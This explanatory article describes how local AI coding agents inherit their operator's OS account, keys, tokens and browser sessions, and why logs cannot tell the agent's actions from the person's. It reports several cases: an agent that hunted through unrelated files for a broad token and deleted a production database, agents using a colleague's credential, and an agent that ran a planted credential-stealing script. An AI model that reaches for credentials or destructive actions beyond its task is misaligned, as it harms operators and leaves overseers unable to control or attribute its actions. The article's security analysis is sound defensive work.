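# Separating an AI agent's credentials from its operator's

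## What a workstation agent is and what it shares with its operator

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands, edit files and call services. A workstation agent, or local agent, does this on a person's own computer. Examples include the coding assistants Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. They take a plain-language instruction, such as to fix a failing test, and then read files, change code and run programs, sometimes for hours and with nobody watching. The operator is the person who starts the agent and on whose behalf it works.

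The agent needs access to files and services to do any of this, and on a workstation it generally gets the operator's. It runs under the operator's account, opens the operator's files and can use the passwords and keys stored on the machine. The essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* points out that people rarely share such full privileges even with other people they trust. The arrangement is convenient because the agent can start work immediately in the operator's own environment. But the operator's password doesn't show a remote service whether a person typed a command or a model generated it.

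### How a local agent works

The language model usually runs in the cloud, on its provider's servers. The program on the laptop is the harness, which passes the model's requests to the files, the network and the shell (the program that accepts typed commands). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the traffic between the two for Codex:

1. The operator types an instruction. The harness adds standing instructions, the name of the current folder and a list of tools that the model may request, and sends all of it to the model.
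2. The model returns either a message for the operator or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output".
3. The harness carries out the tool call on the laptop, appends the output to the earlier text and sends the whole back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

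Codex's shell tool takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit, and starts a new process on the laptop. The process runs the same Git, Python or database client that the operator would start by typing its name. So when an agent changes a database, a database client on the laptop, rather than the model, connects to it. The client uses a credential that it finds on the laptop or that the model has read there and put into the command.

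The model usually runs in the cloud, but Bolin writes that Codex's harness can send its requests to any server that follows the same interface, which could include one on the operator's own machine. Claude Code also runs locally and sends prompts over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Command output becomes part of the next prompt, so if the agent opens a password file, the file's contents leave the laptop too.

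The operator sets a goal, and the model picks the steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Each step depends on what the previous one found, so it is hard to predict which files the task will involve.

Harnesses differ in what they let an agent do. Claude Code can run any command the operator could run from the terminal. In its manual mode it asks before file edits and shell commands, while in its automatic mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on what a process and its children can read, write or contact. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable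 Codex on Windows*, commands can by default write only inside the project folder and have no internet access unless the operator allows it, but they can read files almost anywhere. A command without network access cannot use a password on a remote database, but it can still read the password, and the operator may switch the network on later.

This all applies differently to an agent that runs elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes local sessions, which run in a terminal, a code editor or a desktop application set to "Local", from cloud sessions, which by default run on machines that Anthropic manages. The agent loop is the same in both, but when a cloud session runs on Anthropic's machines, a proxy handles the login to GitHub, the code-hosting service, and the operator's GitHub credentials never enter the machine where the agent's commands run.

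### Accounts and credentials

An operating system gives each person a user account and runs every program the person starts under that account, along with any programs those programs start. Accounts limit what users can do to each other's data. On Windows, for example, Wiesen notes that one user cannot by default read another user's profile folder. There is much less separation between programs run by the same user. Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, written for the password-manager company 1Password, defines a local agent partly as one that runs under the user's operating-system account, and warns that the user's other processes can read the keys and tokens it holds in memory.

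A principal is a name, such as an account, to which a system grants permissions and under which it records actions. One person is usually several principals, with one name on a laptop, another at GitHub and a third in a company database. A credential is anything that proves to a system which principal is making a request. Many credentials are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has a copy.

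This example is fictional, including Ana, the developer, her laptop, her employer and everything that happens to them. Her laptop gives access to six credentials, all of common kinds.

| Ana's credential | How it works | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key | A secret file with which the laptop answers a server's challenge | The company servers she logs in to |
| GitHub command-line token | A string that accompanies each request to GitHub | Her code repositories, and the right to propose changes under her name |
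| Cloud profile | Login settings for the cloud provider's command-line program | Staging (the rehearsal copy of the company's systems) and production (the real one) |
| Package-publishing token | A string that accompanies each upload to a public software library | New versions of a package that other companies install |
| Database password | A line in a project's settings file | Her account on the production database |
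| Logged-in browser | A session cookie, a string that a website issues after login | Every site where she is still logged in |

The laptop uses the SSH key to compute an answer for the server and never sends the key itself. But unless a passphrase or a hardware device protects the key, anyone who copies the file can compute the same answer on another machine, so the key is in practice also a bearer secret.

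### Authentication, authorization and attribution

When Ana's database client connects, the database checks the password against the one on record for her account. This is authentication, which identifies the principal making the request. The database then checks whether that account may perform the requested action, such as deleting a table, which is authorization. Attribution, if it happens, comes later and means establishing which agent or person performed an action. The database's log records an account name, a network address and a time, so attributing an action to Ana from the log requires assuming that only she uses her account.

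That assumption was mostly safe while she worked alone on her laptop, and hardly anyone had reason to spell it out. It no longer holds when an agent runs under her account. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) write in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that an agent's action with a person's credential is "indistinguishable, in every downstream log," from that person's own. This is true of logs that record only the credential and where the request came from. Records on the laptop can hold more. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the operator's home folder.

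Oswal and Cadeddu treat an agent's identity, its permission to act and the proof of what it did as separate problems, each needing its own mechanism. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, made similar distinctions when it asked for public comment on identification, authorization, and auditing and non-repudiation for AI agents (non-repudiation means that an actor cannot credibly deny an action afterwards). According to Culea, a database must establish four things before acting on an agent's request, namely which agent is asking, for whom, whether the agent may do this now, and whether anyone can prove later that it happened. Ana's password establishes at most whose authority is in use and whether that authority is sufficient.

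A victim can detect and stop an attack and still be unable to attribute it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the case to describe an "agent attribution gap", in which the affected service holds the evidence of the actions and the model's vendor holds the evidence of the session and the account behind them. The paper concedes that human attackers cause the same difficulty, but argues that agents add speed, a spread across many systems, and harm that no operator intended.

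### Shared disk, shared origin and reach

Between an agent and its operator on one laptop, the overlap has parts that are easy to run together.

**Shared disk** means that the agent and its operator can read the same files, including files that hold credentials. Because Ana can open the settings file that contains the database password, her agent can open it too.

**Shared origin** means that the agent's and the operator's requests come from the same account, machine, network address or browser session. If Ana and her agent each run a command against the production database, both commands arrive from her home network address under her database account.

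**Reach** is everything that can be read or changed, directly or through intermediate steps, with the credentials the agent can read or use. For example, Ana's SSH key opens a server, and a file on that server may contain another password. Her publishing token can't be used to change anything inside her own company, but it can be used to put new code on the machines of everyone who installs the package.

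An agent can share some of these with its operator without sharing the others. An agent in one of Anthropic's cloud sessions reads none of the operator's local files and sends nothing from the operator's home IP address, but it can still reach the GitHub repository through the proxy. If Ana moved all her passwords off the disk but left her browser open to an agent that can operate it, the agent could still reach every site where she was logged in, and its requests would carry her session.

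Disk and reach affect what the agent can do, and origin affects whether people can tell who did it. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. Taking the production password away from Ana's agent limits the damage it can do, but its remaining actions still appear under her name. A token that names both the agent and the person makes the log clearer but doesn't by itself reduce what the agent can delete.

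In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, mostly because of the credentials it could reach. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By the founder's account, reported in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it was doing a routine task in staging when a credential did not match. It searched unrelated files, found a powerful token and used it. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the token was on the user's machine and gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also issued tokens limited to a single workspace or project (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway's API deleted the database immediately, whereas a deletion through its web dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours.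 Railway later recovered the data and added the same 48-hour window to the API.

According to both accounts, the agent sent the command, so nobody had to work that out from Railway's records. That might have been hard, because the command that Abdelwahab reproduces consists of an address, a token and a request to delete a volume, and nothing in it marks the sender as an agent. Railway's interface treated it like a command from a person's terminal or an automated build.

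Attribution can also go wrong when the damage is slight. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three coding models continue real programming sessions in which the agent's own login failed and a colleague's valid credential sat in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, which put the work under her name. In some runs the agent never came across the credential, so the figures probably understate how often a model that finds one will use it. A second model simulated the user and the computer, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in real offices.

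### Ana's deleted table

At 23:40 Ana leaves her agent fixing a failing test in a mode that does not wait for her approval, and goes to bed. At 02:14 the production database receives a command to delete a table, sent with her database password from her home IP address, and deletes the table. The agent's harness cannot undo this. Claude Code, for example, keeps copies of the files it edits so that the operator can restore them, but Anthropic warns that these checkpoints do not cover remote databases.

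The agent is the obvious suspect and may well be responsible. It may have run a test that clears its database before each run, using a settings file that pointed at production. The fix would then be to give the test its own database and keep the production password where the agent cannot use it. Or the agent may have run the command because of a prompt injection, text it read while working and mistook for instructions, perhaps in a package's documentation. Moving the password would help here too, but the company would also need to find the text before another agent read it, and check what else the agent did that night.

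Ana could also have done it herself. She may have woken up, remembered some old test data and typed the command into the wrong window. In that case, new limits on the agent would not prevent another such mistake, and she needs a database account for daily work without permission to delete tables.

An outsider could also be responsible. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) shows an agent that followed a project's instructions and ran a script that collected SSH keys and cloud credentials and sent them to an external server. The home address does not rule out an outsider, because a malicious program on Ana's laptop would use the same connection. If an outsider was responsible, she has to replace all six credentials at once and stop using the laptop until someone has examined it.

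If the company is wrong about who sent the command, it will respond to the wrong problem. If it blames the agent for an intruder's work, it rewrites the agent's settings while the intruder keeps five other ways in. If it blames Ana for what the agent did, it disciplines an employee who was asleep, and a colleague's agent can still delete another table in the same way. A delay on deletions, like the one Railway introduced, would have reduced the loss whoever sent the command, but the company still wouldn't know which of the other repairs to make.

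## Why the computer and the remote services see one person

The production database deleted Ana's table because the command came with her password. If the command came from her laptop, the laptop ran it because the process that issued it was running under her account. Both would have done the same whether Ana or her agent had chosen the command. Operating systems and online services normally work this way, and it usually causes no trouble.

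The command `git push` is an everyday example. Git is a program developers use to track versions of their code. A commit is a saved set of changes, and `git push` sends commits to a server such as GitHub's. Suppose Ana's laptop runs Linux and she has registered her SSH key with GitHub and with the company's servers. Sometimes she types `git push` in a terminal, and sometimes her agent runs it after fixing a bug.

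### What a new process inherits

A process is a running program. On Linux, one process starts another by first copying itself with the `fork` system call. The copy, called the child process, then loads a different program with the `execve` system call. When Ana types `git push`, her shell copies itself and the copy loads Git. When the agent runs the same command, the harness starts Git directly or through a shell. In both cases, Git inherits from the process that started it nearly everything that determines its permissions.

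The kernel, the core of the operating system, identifies users by number. If Ana is user 1000, her shell has that number and so does everything the shell starts. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, where "credentials" means these numbers rather than passwords and keys, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. A process has several user IDs, including the real ID, which determines who owns it, and the effective ID, which determines most of what it may do. All of them are 1000 for Ana's shell, for the harness and for Git in either case.

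The kernel uses user IDs to control signals between processes as well as access to files, so the agent can shut down Ana's other programs. A process can ask the kernel for a different user ID, but without administrator rights it can't simply take someone else's. A harness that Ana starts in the ordinary way therefore can't move Git to a separate account by itself. She or an administrator would have to set that up first.

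The child also starts in its parent's current folder and gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are short pieces of text in the form `name=value`. The manual page *environ(7)* lists common ones, such as the user's name, the home folder and the folders to search for programs. Developers often put tokens there too. For instance, a command-line program from UiPath, an automation software company, can take its login from an environment variable, a saved login or another UiPath program on the same machine. According to UiPath's *Governance and trust*, a token in the environment takes priority over the saved login if a particular setting is on. If Ana sets such a token in her terminal in the morning and then starts her agent there, the agent's UiPath commands will use that token, even if she has forgotten about it. A harness can leave variables out when it starts a command, but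 somebody has to decide which ones.

Git reaches Ana's SSH key through one environment variable. Many developers load their keys into ssh-agent, a program unrelated to AI agents. It holds private keys in memory and uses them on request, so the user doesn't have to type a passphrase for every connection. When ssh-agent starts, it creates a socket, a connection point with a path like a file's, and stores the path in the variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. Git inherits this path rather than an open connection, and the SSH program that Git starts uses it to connect to ssh-agent and request a signature.

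OpenBSD's manual page *ssh-agent(1)* states that only the current user can open the program's socket, but warns that it is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user." An AI agent running under Ana's account is another instance of the same user. A passphrase on the key file does not help once Ana has typed it and loaded the key, and by default a loaded key has no time limit. The program does refuse some requests, and by default it won't let certain hardware-backed keys sign data that looks like a website login. But that rule concerns the data being signed and applies equally to Ana's requests and the agent's.

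### How Linux checks access to a file

Suppose the agent wants to read the project settings file that holds the production database password. The manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes what the kernel does with such a request:

1. The kernel follows the path to the file one folder at a time. At each folder it checks whether the process has permission to search there, and it returns "Permission denied" if not.
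2. At the file, the kernel compares the process's effective user ID with the ID of the file's owner. (Strictly, Linux uses a separate filesystem ID, which is ordinarily the same number.) If they are equal, the owner's permissions apply.
3. If they differ, the kernel checks whether the file's group is one of the process's groups. If it is, the group's permissions apply, and otherwise those for everybody else do.
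4. Each set of permissions consists of three bits, for reading, writing and executing. If the read bit is on, the process can read the file.

Ana may have given the file the strictest usual setting, which lets only its owner read or write it. Her agent can still read it, because the agent's process has user ID 1000 and user 1000 owns the file. The permission check doesn't depend on the program's name, which process started it, or whether anyone touched the keyboard.

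The check does work between accounts. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* contains a record of user 1000 trying to read an SSH server's settings file. The file belongs to root, the administrator account, and only root may read it, so the kernel refused. It would refuse Ana's agent too. Root bypasses these permissions, so an agent that can run commands as root can read every user's files. A sandbox can add narrower rules for particular processes.

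### What Linux can record about a process

Linux also has an audit system, which can log selected events, such as each attempt to open a certain file. Its records include an audit login ID, which connects actions with people by identifying the account each person originally logged in to. If an administrator logs in as herself and then switches to root, her current user ID becomes root's, but her login ID remains her own.

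The programs through which users enter the system set this number. The manual page *pam_loginuid(8)* (2023) lists the text login, the graphical login screen, the SSH server and the schedulers that run jobs at set times, among others. It warns against setting the number again in `sudo` or `su`, the commands for acting as another user, because that would defeat the number's purpose. Child processes inherit the number. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates this with a user whose ID is 1000. When he opens a root shell with `sudo`, his user ID changes to 0 but his login ID remains 1000, and it is still 1000 when he starts another shell inside the root shell.

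This works well for telling administrators apart, but it makes Ana and her agent look the same, because the agent's processes descend from her login. If the agent uses `sudo` to install a package, the log will show an action by root with Ana's login ID, and an auditor who relies on that field will conclude that Ana did it. If the agent instead starts with the machine as a background service, its login ID is -1, meaning that nobody logged in, according to STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must generate audit records* (2026), which reproduces a security rule for Red Hat's version of Linux.

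Sources disagree on whether an ordinary user can change the field. Grubb (2006), in *audit_setloginuid(3)*, writes that only a program with a special audit privilege, normally one running as root, may set it. STIG Viewer's *RHEL 9 audit system must protect logon UIDs from unauthorized change* (2026) warns that unprivileged users can change it unless the system prevents them. A company relying on the field should therefore follow that rule and lock it, especially on laptops where the owner, and so the agent, can run commands as root.

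Other fields in the audit log can differ between Ana and her agent. Red Hat's sample record includes the process number, its parent's number, the terminal, the login session, the command name and the program path. The session, command and program would be the same for both. The parent number would differ, but an investigator can learn little from it alone. If the harness starts a shell and the shell starts Git, Git's immediate parent is a shell in both cases, and the harness is the parent of the agent's shell. To find the harness, an investigator needs earlier records that show which program had which number and what started it. The audit system writes these records only if someone has configured it to.

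The terminal is less predictable. A child process normally inherits its parent's terminal, but a process can start a new session, which has no terminal until one of its processes opens one. Some harnesses might run commands in Ana's terminal, others in a separate one or in none. A record that lists no terminal could come from an agent, a scheduled job, or a button in her code editor.

### Windows and macOS

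Windows achieves a similar result by a different method. After accepting Ana's password, Windows creates an access token, which is an object inside the operating system that describes her account, rather than a string like her GitHub token. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that every process that runs on her behalf has a copy. The token lists her account's identifier, her groups, her privileges and the current login session's identifier. When a process tries to open a protected object, such as a file, Windows uses the token to identify the user.

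A new process runs in the security context of the process that created it, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)*. So if Ana starts a harness and the harness starts Git, Git gets Ana's identity. Windows has other functions that start a process as a different user, and a program can also create a restricted copy of a token, with some groups disabled and some privileges removed. But neither happens by default, so the harness's developers have to add it.

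Apple's macOS has Unix file permissions like those of Linux and adds permissions for individual applications through a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). TCC prompts the user to allow or deny an application's use of the camera. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) lists what the system protects, including the microphone, the user's location, contacts and calendar, files in the desktop, documents and downloads folders, and other applications' data.

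macOS takes the program into account when it applies its privacy settings, but this doesn't necessarily give an agent fewer permissions than its operator. A command such as `git` has no entry of its own in those settings. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that TCC follows the chain of processes upwards until it reaches an application responsible for the request. For a command in Terminal, Apple's terminal program, that application is Terminal. If Ana has allowed Terminal to read her documents folder, an agent she starts in Terminal can read it too.

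Which process macOS holds responsible for a program depends on how the program starts. Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* describes a test application that requested access to the calendar. macOS held the application itself responsible when the developer opened it from Finder, the macOS file browser, or with the `open` command, but not when the developer started it directly from a terminal. Qt also reports that Qt Creator, its program for writing and testing software, had become the responsible process for all the applications that users launched from it. An agent inside a code editor could likewise use permissions that Ana once gave the editor for some other purpose.

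Application permissions also leave out much of what an agent could misuse. The Eclectic Light Company's list of protected folders covers the desktop, documents, downloads, cloud storage, external and network drives, and backups, but not the hidden folder in the home directory where SSH keys usually are. The keychain, macOS's own password store, can keep a list of the programs that may read an entry without asking the user. If Git's helper program is on the list for Ana's GitHub password, it can read the password whether Ana or her agent ran Git.

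### What the remote service receives

After these local checks, the request leaves the laptop. With `git push` over SSH, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. Git starts the SSH program, which connects to GitHub.
2. GitHub requires proof that the caller can use a registered key. The SSH program gets a signature from ssh-agent and sends it.
3. GitHub checks the signature against the public key on file and finds the account to which that key belongs, which is Ana's.
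4. GitHub checks whether Ana's account may write to the repository, and if so accepts the commits.

If the laptop uses a token over the web instead, GitHub looks up the account that owns the token, and the rest is the same. Either way, GitHub identifies the account from the credential, and the laptop does not send the user ID, the login ID or the parent process.

A service can also record details of the request itself. GitHub publishes the fields that its security log contains for each kind of event. When a user creates a gist, a small shared text, the log entry includes the account, the time, the action, the token's permissions and the name of the client software. Entries for some other events include a hash of the token, which lets GitHub tell tokens apart without storing them in the log. The hash would distinguish Ana's requests from her agent's if they used different tokens, but hers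 is the only one on the laptop. Some entries also have a field for whether the actor is a bot, but the actor here is Ana's account, so there is no reason to expect the field to mark her agent's work.

Services also receive a network address with every connection, and many keep it, but Ana and her agent share that too.

According to its documentation, UiPath records the identity its command-line program used to sign in, "and nothing beyond it." However, the program can often tell which coding agent started it, and by default it sends this to UiPath in its usage statistics, along with the user's account number and a session identifier. The statistics include only the first word or two of each subcommand, and the user can turn them off with one setting. They might help an investigator, but UiPath collects them to learn which functions people use and where they fail, not to establish who did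 something.

A stricter login does not change this. Ana may have to pass a second check on her phone when she signs in to UiPath through her browser, but the agent can then use the session that the login created without her password or phone. The second check is good evidence that Ana was there when she signed in, but the session can still be open hours later when she is asleep.

### One command, two callers

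The table compares the two ways of running `git push` from Ana's Linux laptop. Linux can record the first four fields locally. The next five describe the connection to GitHub, and the last two are part of the commit.

| Field | Ana types the command | Her agent runs it | Comparison | Can the caller set it freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | 1000 | 1000 | Match | No |
| Audit login ID | 1000 | 1000 | Match | No, if the administrator has locked it |
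| Parent process | Her shell | The harness, or a shell that it started | Differ | Partly, by starting Git through another program |
| Terminal | Her terminal window | The same one, another one or none | May differ | Partly, by opening a new terminal or running without one |
| SSH key | Ana's | Ana's | Match | No, the caller needs a key that it can use |
| GitHub account | Ana's | Ana's | Match | No, it follows from the key |
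| Network address | Ana's home | Ana's home | Match | Partly, by going through another machine |
| Client name | The laptop's Git and SSH software | The same software | Match | Yes |
| Time of arrival | When Ana pushes | When the agent pushes | Differ | Only by choosing when to push |
| Git author and committer | Ana | Ana, unless someone changes the settings | Match by default | Yes |
| Co-author line | Usually none | Sometimes the agent's name | May differ | Yes |

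The parent process and terminal are the best evidence of whether a person typed the command, but GitHub receives neither. An investigator with only GitHub's records has just the time and whatever the agent wrote about itself. How strong each field is as evidence depends on the case, as a later section discusses.

### Names that the caller writes

Git stores two names in each commit. The author is the person who wrote the change, and the committer is the person who added it to the repository. Both come from a name and email address in the local machine's settings, which anyone can change with one command and Git does not verify. If the email address matches that of a GitHub account, GitHub shows the commit as that person's work, even if a different account pushed it. This is useful because developers often push commits that colleagues wrote, but it means the author's name is an unverified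 claim by whoever made the commit.

When the agent uses Ana's settings, the statement is wrong even though nobody lied. In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w describes such a case. Claude Code, running on kody-w's machine, wrote 338 lines of code for a project named Gastown, made its own copy of the repository, pushed the changes and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to include them. The project accepted it on January 25, 2026. Git and GitHub both credited kody-w, who reports having written none of the code and having learned of the contribution only weeks later, when somebody mentioned it.

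The pull request's description included the line "Generated with Claude Code", so a careful reader could have found out that an AI tool was used. But the author field and the list of contributors did not mention it. As kody-w points out, maintainers decide whether to trust a contribution partly by looking at the contributor's profile, and here the profile belonged to someone who had taken no part in the work.

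By convention, a line beginning with "Co-Authored-By" at the end of a Git commit message names an additional author, and GitHub displays that name. kody-w objects that this suggests two people working together, when the agent had worked alone, and proposes a "Generated-By" line that GitHub and similar sites would recognize and display. This would make honest records more accurate, but records would be just as easy to falsify, because the software that makes the commit would also write this line, and anyone could leave it out or type it in by hand.

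A person can also pass off their own work as an agent's. safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes how easy this was with Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. After Copilot had completed a task in one of the writer's repositories, the writer copied the name and email address it had used as committer into a new commit and opened a pull request. The pull request page showed the commit as Copilot's. The only visible sign that it wasn't was the lack of the green "Verified" badge that GitHub puts on commits with a valid signature.

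This matters when someone has to work out who caused damage. If a commit under an agent's name breaks something, the agent may have made it, but a colleague who wanted to avoid blame could have made the same commit in a minute. Ana's name on a commit likewise doesn't show that she wrote it, or even that it came from her laptop.

Any other system that accepts a caller's own description of itself has the same weakness. A program that connects to a web service usually sends a client name, and it can send any name. Oswal and Cadeddu warn about agent software that puts the caller's identity in a message header for another program to read and act on. In such a system, they write, "the agent chooses its own principal." They recommend taking the identity from the credential that secured the connection instead. That is sound advice, but it distinguishes the agent from its operator only if the two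 have different credentials.

### What a signature proves

A signature is stronger than a name because making one requires a secret. To sign a commit, Git has a program compute a value from the commit's contents and a private key. GitHub checks the value against the public key on the user's account and shows the badge if they match. Changing the commit afterwards makes the signature invalid. Someone who copies Copilot's name without a suitable key cannot produce a valid signature for it, so the fake commit had no badge.

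A missing badge is a warning sign only if genuine commits have one, and at the time of safnet's experiment, Copilot's own commits were unsigned too. The repository required signatures, so the writer had to turn that requirement off before accepting Copilot's real work. The writer concluded that the agent's usefulness justified this, given the team's code reviews and other checks. That may have been reasonable, but it removed a rule that would have blocked fake and genuine commits alike. According to the post, GitHub also signs the final merge into a project's main branch, but that signature shows that GitHub carried out the merge, not who wrote the code.

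If Ana shares her signing key with her agent, a valid signature proves that the commit hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signer could use her key. The signer could be Ana, her agent or any other program running under her account. GitHub's security log has an event for adding an SSH key to an account as a signing key, so the key Ana uses to connect can also sign her commits. If that key is loaded in ssh-agent, the AI agent can have commits signed without reading the key. If Ana has set Git to sign every commit, Git will also sign the agent's commits without being asked, because it reads the same settings.

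So the agent's commit can arrive with Ana's name and a green badge. The badge is correct, since the signature is valid and the key is hers. But a colleague who takes it to mean that Ana wrote or reviewed the change will be wrong, and probably more confident than if the commit were unsigned. The signature does rule out people who never had access to the key, which leaves Ana, the software on her laptop, and anyone who has stolen the key or taken control of the machine.

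A signature can distinguish Ana from her agent only if each has a key that the other cannot use. Ana could keep hers on a device that requires a touch for every signature, and the agent could sign under its own identity, which GitHub offers for some kinds of software. But if her old key stays on the laptop and GitHub still accepts it, the agent can keep signing as Ana.

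## Where credentials are kept and what that lets an agent do

Giving the agent its own key does little good while it can still use Ana's credentials, and where she keeps them determines whether it can. A password in a text file and an SSH key loaded in ssh-agent both let the agent log in to a server as Ana. The agent can also send the password to another machine, but it can't get the SSH key from ssh-agent, which only returns signatures. For each storage place, it therefore helps to ask whether a process running under Ana's account can read the secret, use it without reading it, or copy it elsewhere, and whether the laptop records the use.

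### Seven places on a laptop

The table assumes that the agent runs under Ana's account with no administrator rights and no sandbox, which could block some of these reads.

| Place | Can the agent read the secret? | Can it use the secret without reading it? | Can it copy the secret elsewhere? | Does the laptop record the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Yes | Yes, through a program that loads the file | Yes | Not by default |
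| Environment variable | Yes | Yes, through any command that inherits it | Yes | Not by default |
| Command-line login cache | Usually | Yes, by running the program | Usually | Rarely |
| ssh-agent | No | Yes, while the key is loaded | No | Not by default |
| System keychain | Depends on the system and the entry | Yes, through a program that the keychain trusts | Only if it can read it | Rarely, though some systems ask the user first |
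| Browser session | Depends on the browser and the system | Yes, if it can operate the browser | Only if it can read the cookie | In the browsing history, if it uses the browser |
| Hardware key | No | Only if the key needs no touch, or someone touches it | No | Rarely |

Plain files give the least protection, because the kernel lets any process running under Ana's account read what she can read. Many developers list their settings files in `.gitignore`, which tells Git to leave them out of the repository. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security foundation, points out that this affects only Git, since AI tools read files directly from the disk.

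Programs also write secrets into files where people don't expect to find them. A security specialist writing for ironPeak had approved commands that contained database passwords and API keys (strings that identify a caller to an online service). The coding agent saved those commands, including the secrets, in its local settings file, which the specialist committed to a Git repository by mistake. Session transcripts like Claude Code's carry a similar risk, because a password the agent prints is saved to a second file on the disk.

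An agent that needs one secret from a file often gets the others too. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer, a security vendor, reported after observing it with its own monitoring product. A quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI provider. If the GitLab token had been in its own file, those reads would have exposed only that token.

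OWASP advises developers to keep secrets in environment variables, vault services or encrypted stores, and never in files inside the project. Environment variables help keep secrets out of the Git repository, but the agent's commands normally inherit them, and one short command prints them all. In NordLayer's case, the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the settings file when it retrieved all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

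Command-line programs for GitHub and the cloud providers save the user's login so that she doesn't have to sign in for every command. Some save it in a plain file and others in the system keychain. Either way, an agent can often run the program and act with the user's login. Some of these programs, including GitHub's, also have a command that prints the current token for use in scripts. Cloud logins often expire within hours, which limits how long a copied token is useful.

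With ssh-agent, the AI agent can't copy the key, but it may be able to turn temporary use into lasting access. Once it has logged in to a server with Ana's key, it could add another public key to those the server accepts for her account. That key would keep working after Ana unloaded or even replaced her own. She can load her key with an option that requires her to confirm each use, but then she has to confirm her own connections too.

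System keychains encrypt their contents on disk, which protects Ana if somebody steals her laptop while it is off. They protect her less from programs that run while she is logged in. The usual keychain on Linux desktops unlocks at login, and any program in her session can then read its entries. Windows works in much the same way for ordinary saved passwords. On macOS, an agent can run a program that has access to the keychain, such as Git's helper, and read the credentials it prints.

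An agent that operates Ana's browser can use her logged-in sessions without reading her cookies. Browsers keep cookies in files in the user's profile, and some encrypt them with a key from the system keychain, so the agent can't always read them. A copied cookie usually works on another machine until the session ends, unless the website ties sessions to one device.

A hardware key keeps its private key inside a separate device and can require a touch before each signature. If it does, the agent can't use the key while Ana is asleep. But the key protects only the login, so the agent can still use the session that follows.

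### How often secrets end up in files

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly totals starting at 11 million in 2021. Much of the latest increase reflects GitHub's growth. Public commits rose 43% in 2025, to about 1.94 billion, so new secrets per commit fell slightly.

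Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, because people who use Claude Code may be less experienced or may work on projects that need more API keys. GitGuardian also stresses that developers still decide which changes to accept.

GitGuardian found that companies' internal repositories are about six times as likely to contain secrets as public ones, and that about 28% of incidents start outside repositories, such as in chat messages, support tickets and wikis. An agent with Ana's browser session can often read those too. GitGuardian also retested credentials in January 2026 that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

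Agents have added another kind of file that holds secrets. Many agents connect to outside services through tool servers, programs that offer functions such as looking up an address or querying a database. A common standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains how tool servers get their credentials. Some services support OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited, short-lived access without giving it her password. Others require a long-lived API key. Most tool servers receive the key as a command-line argument or an environment variable, often from a configuration file that the AI application manages. Trail of Bits saw this in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the database program Postgres.

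GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. It blames setup guides that tell users to put API keys directly into the file. The count covers only published files, and presumably many more sit on private machines.

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, written for the security company Astrix, looked at the tool servers themselves. He collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, the introductory page that explains how to install and use the software. According to the model:

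- 88% of the servers required credentials.
- About 53% used static API keys or access tokens, which usually stay valid for a long time.
- 8.5% used OAuth.
- For 26.4%, the model could not tell which type of credential the server used.
- 79% of the API keys reached the server simply through environment variables.

These figures are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real tool servers, and nobody checked the code. Skverer himself thinks the 88% is probably inaccurate, because the model may have counted servers that mention credentials only in passing. But static keys were about six times as common as OAuth, and the errors he describes would have to be very large to reverse that.

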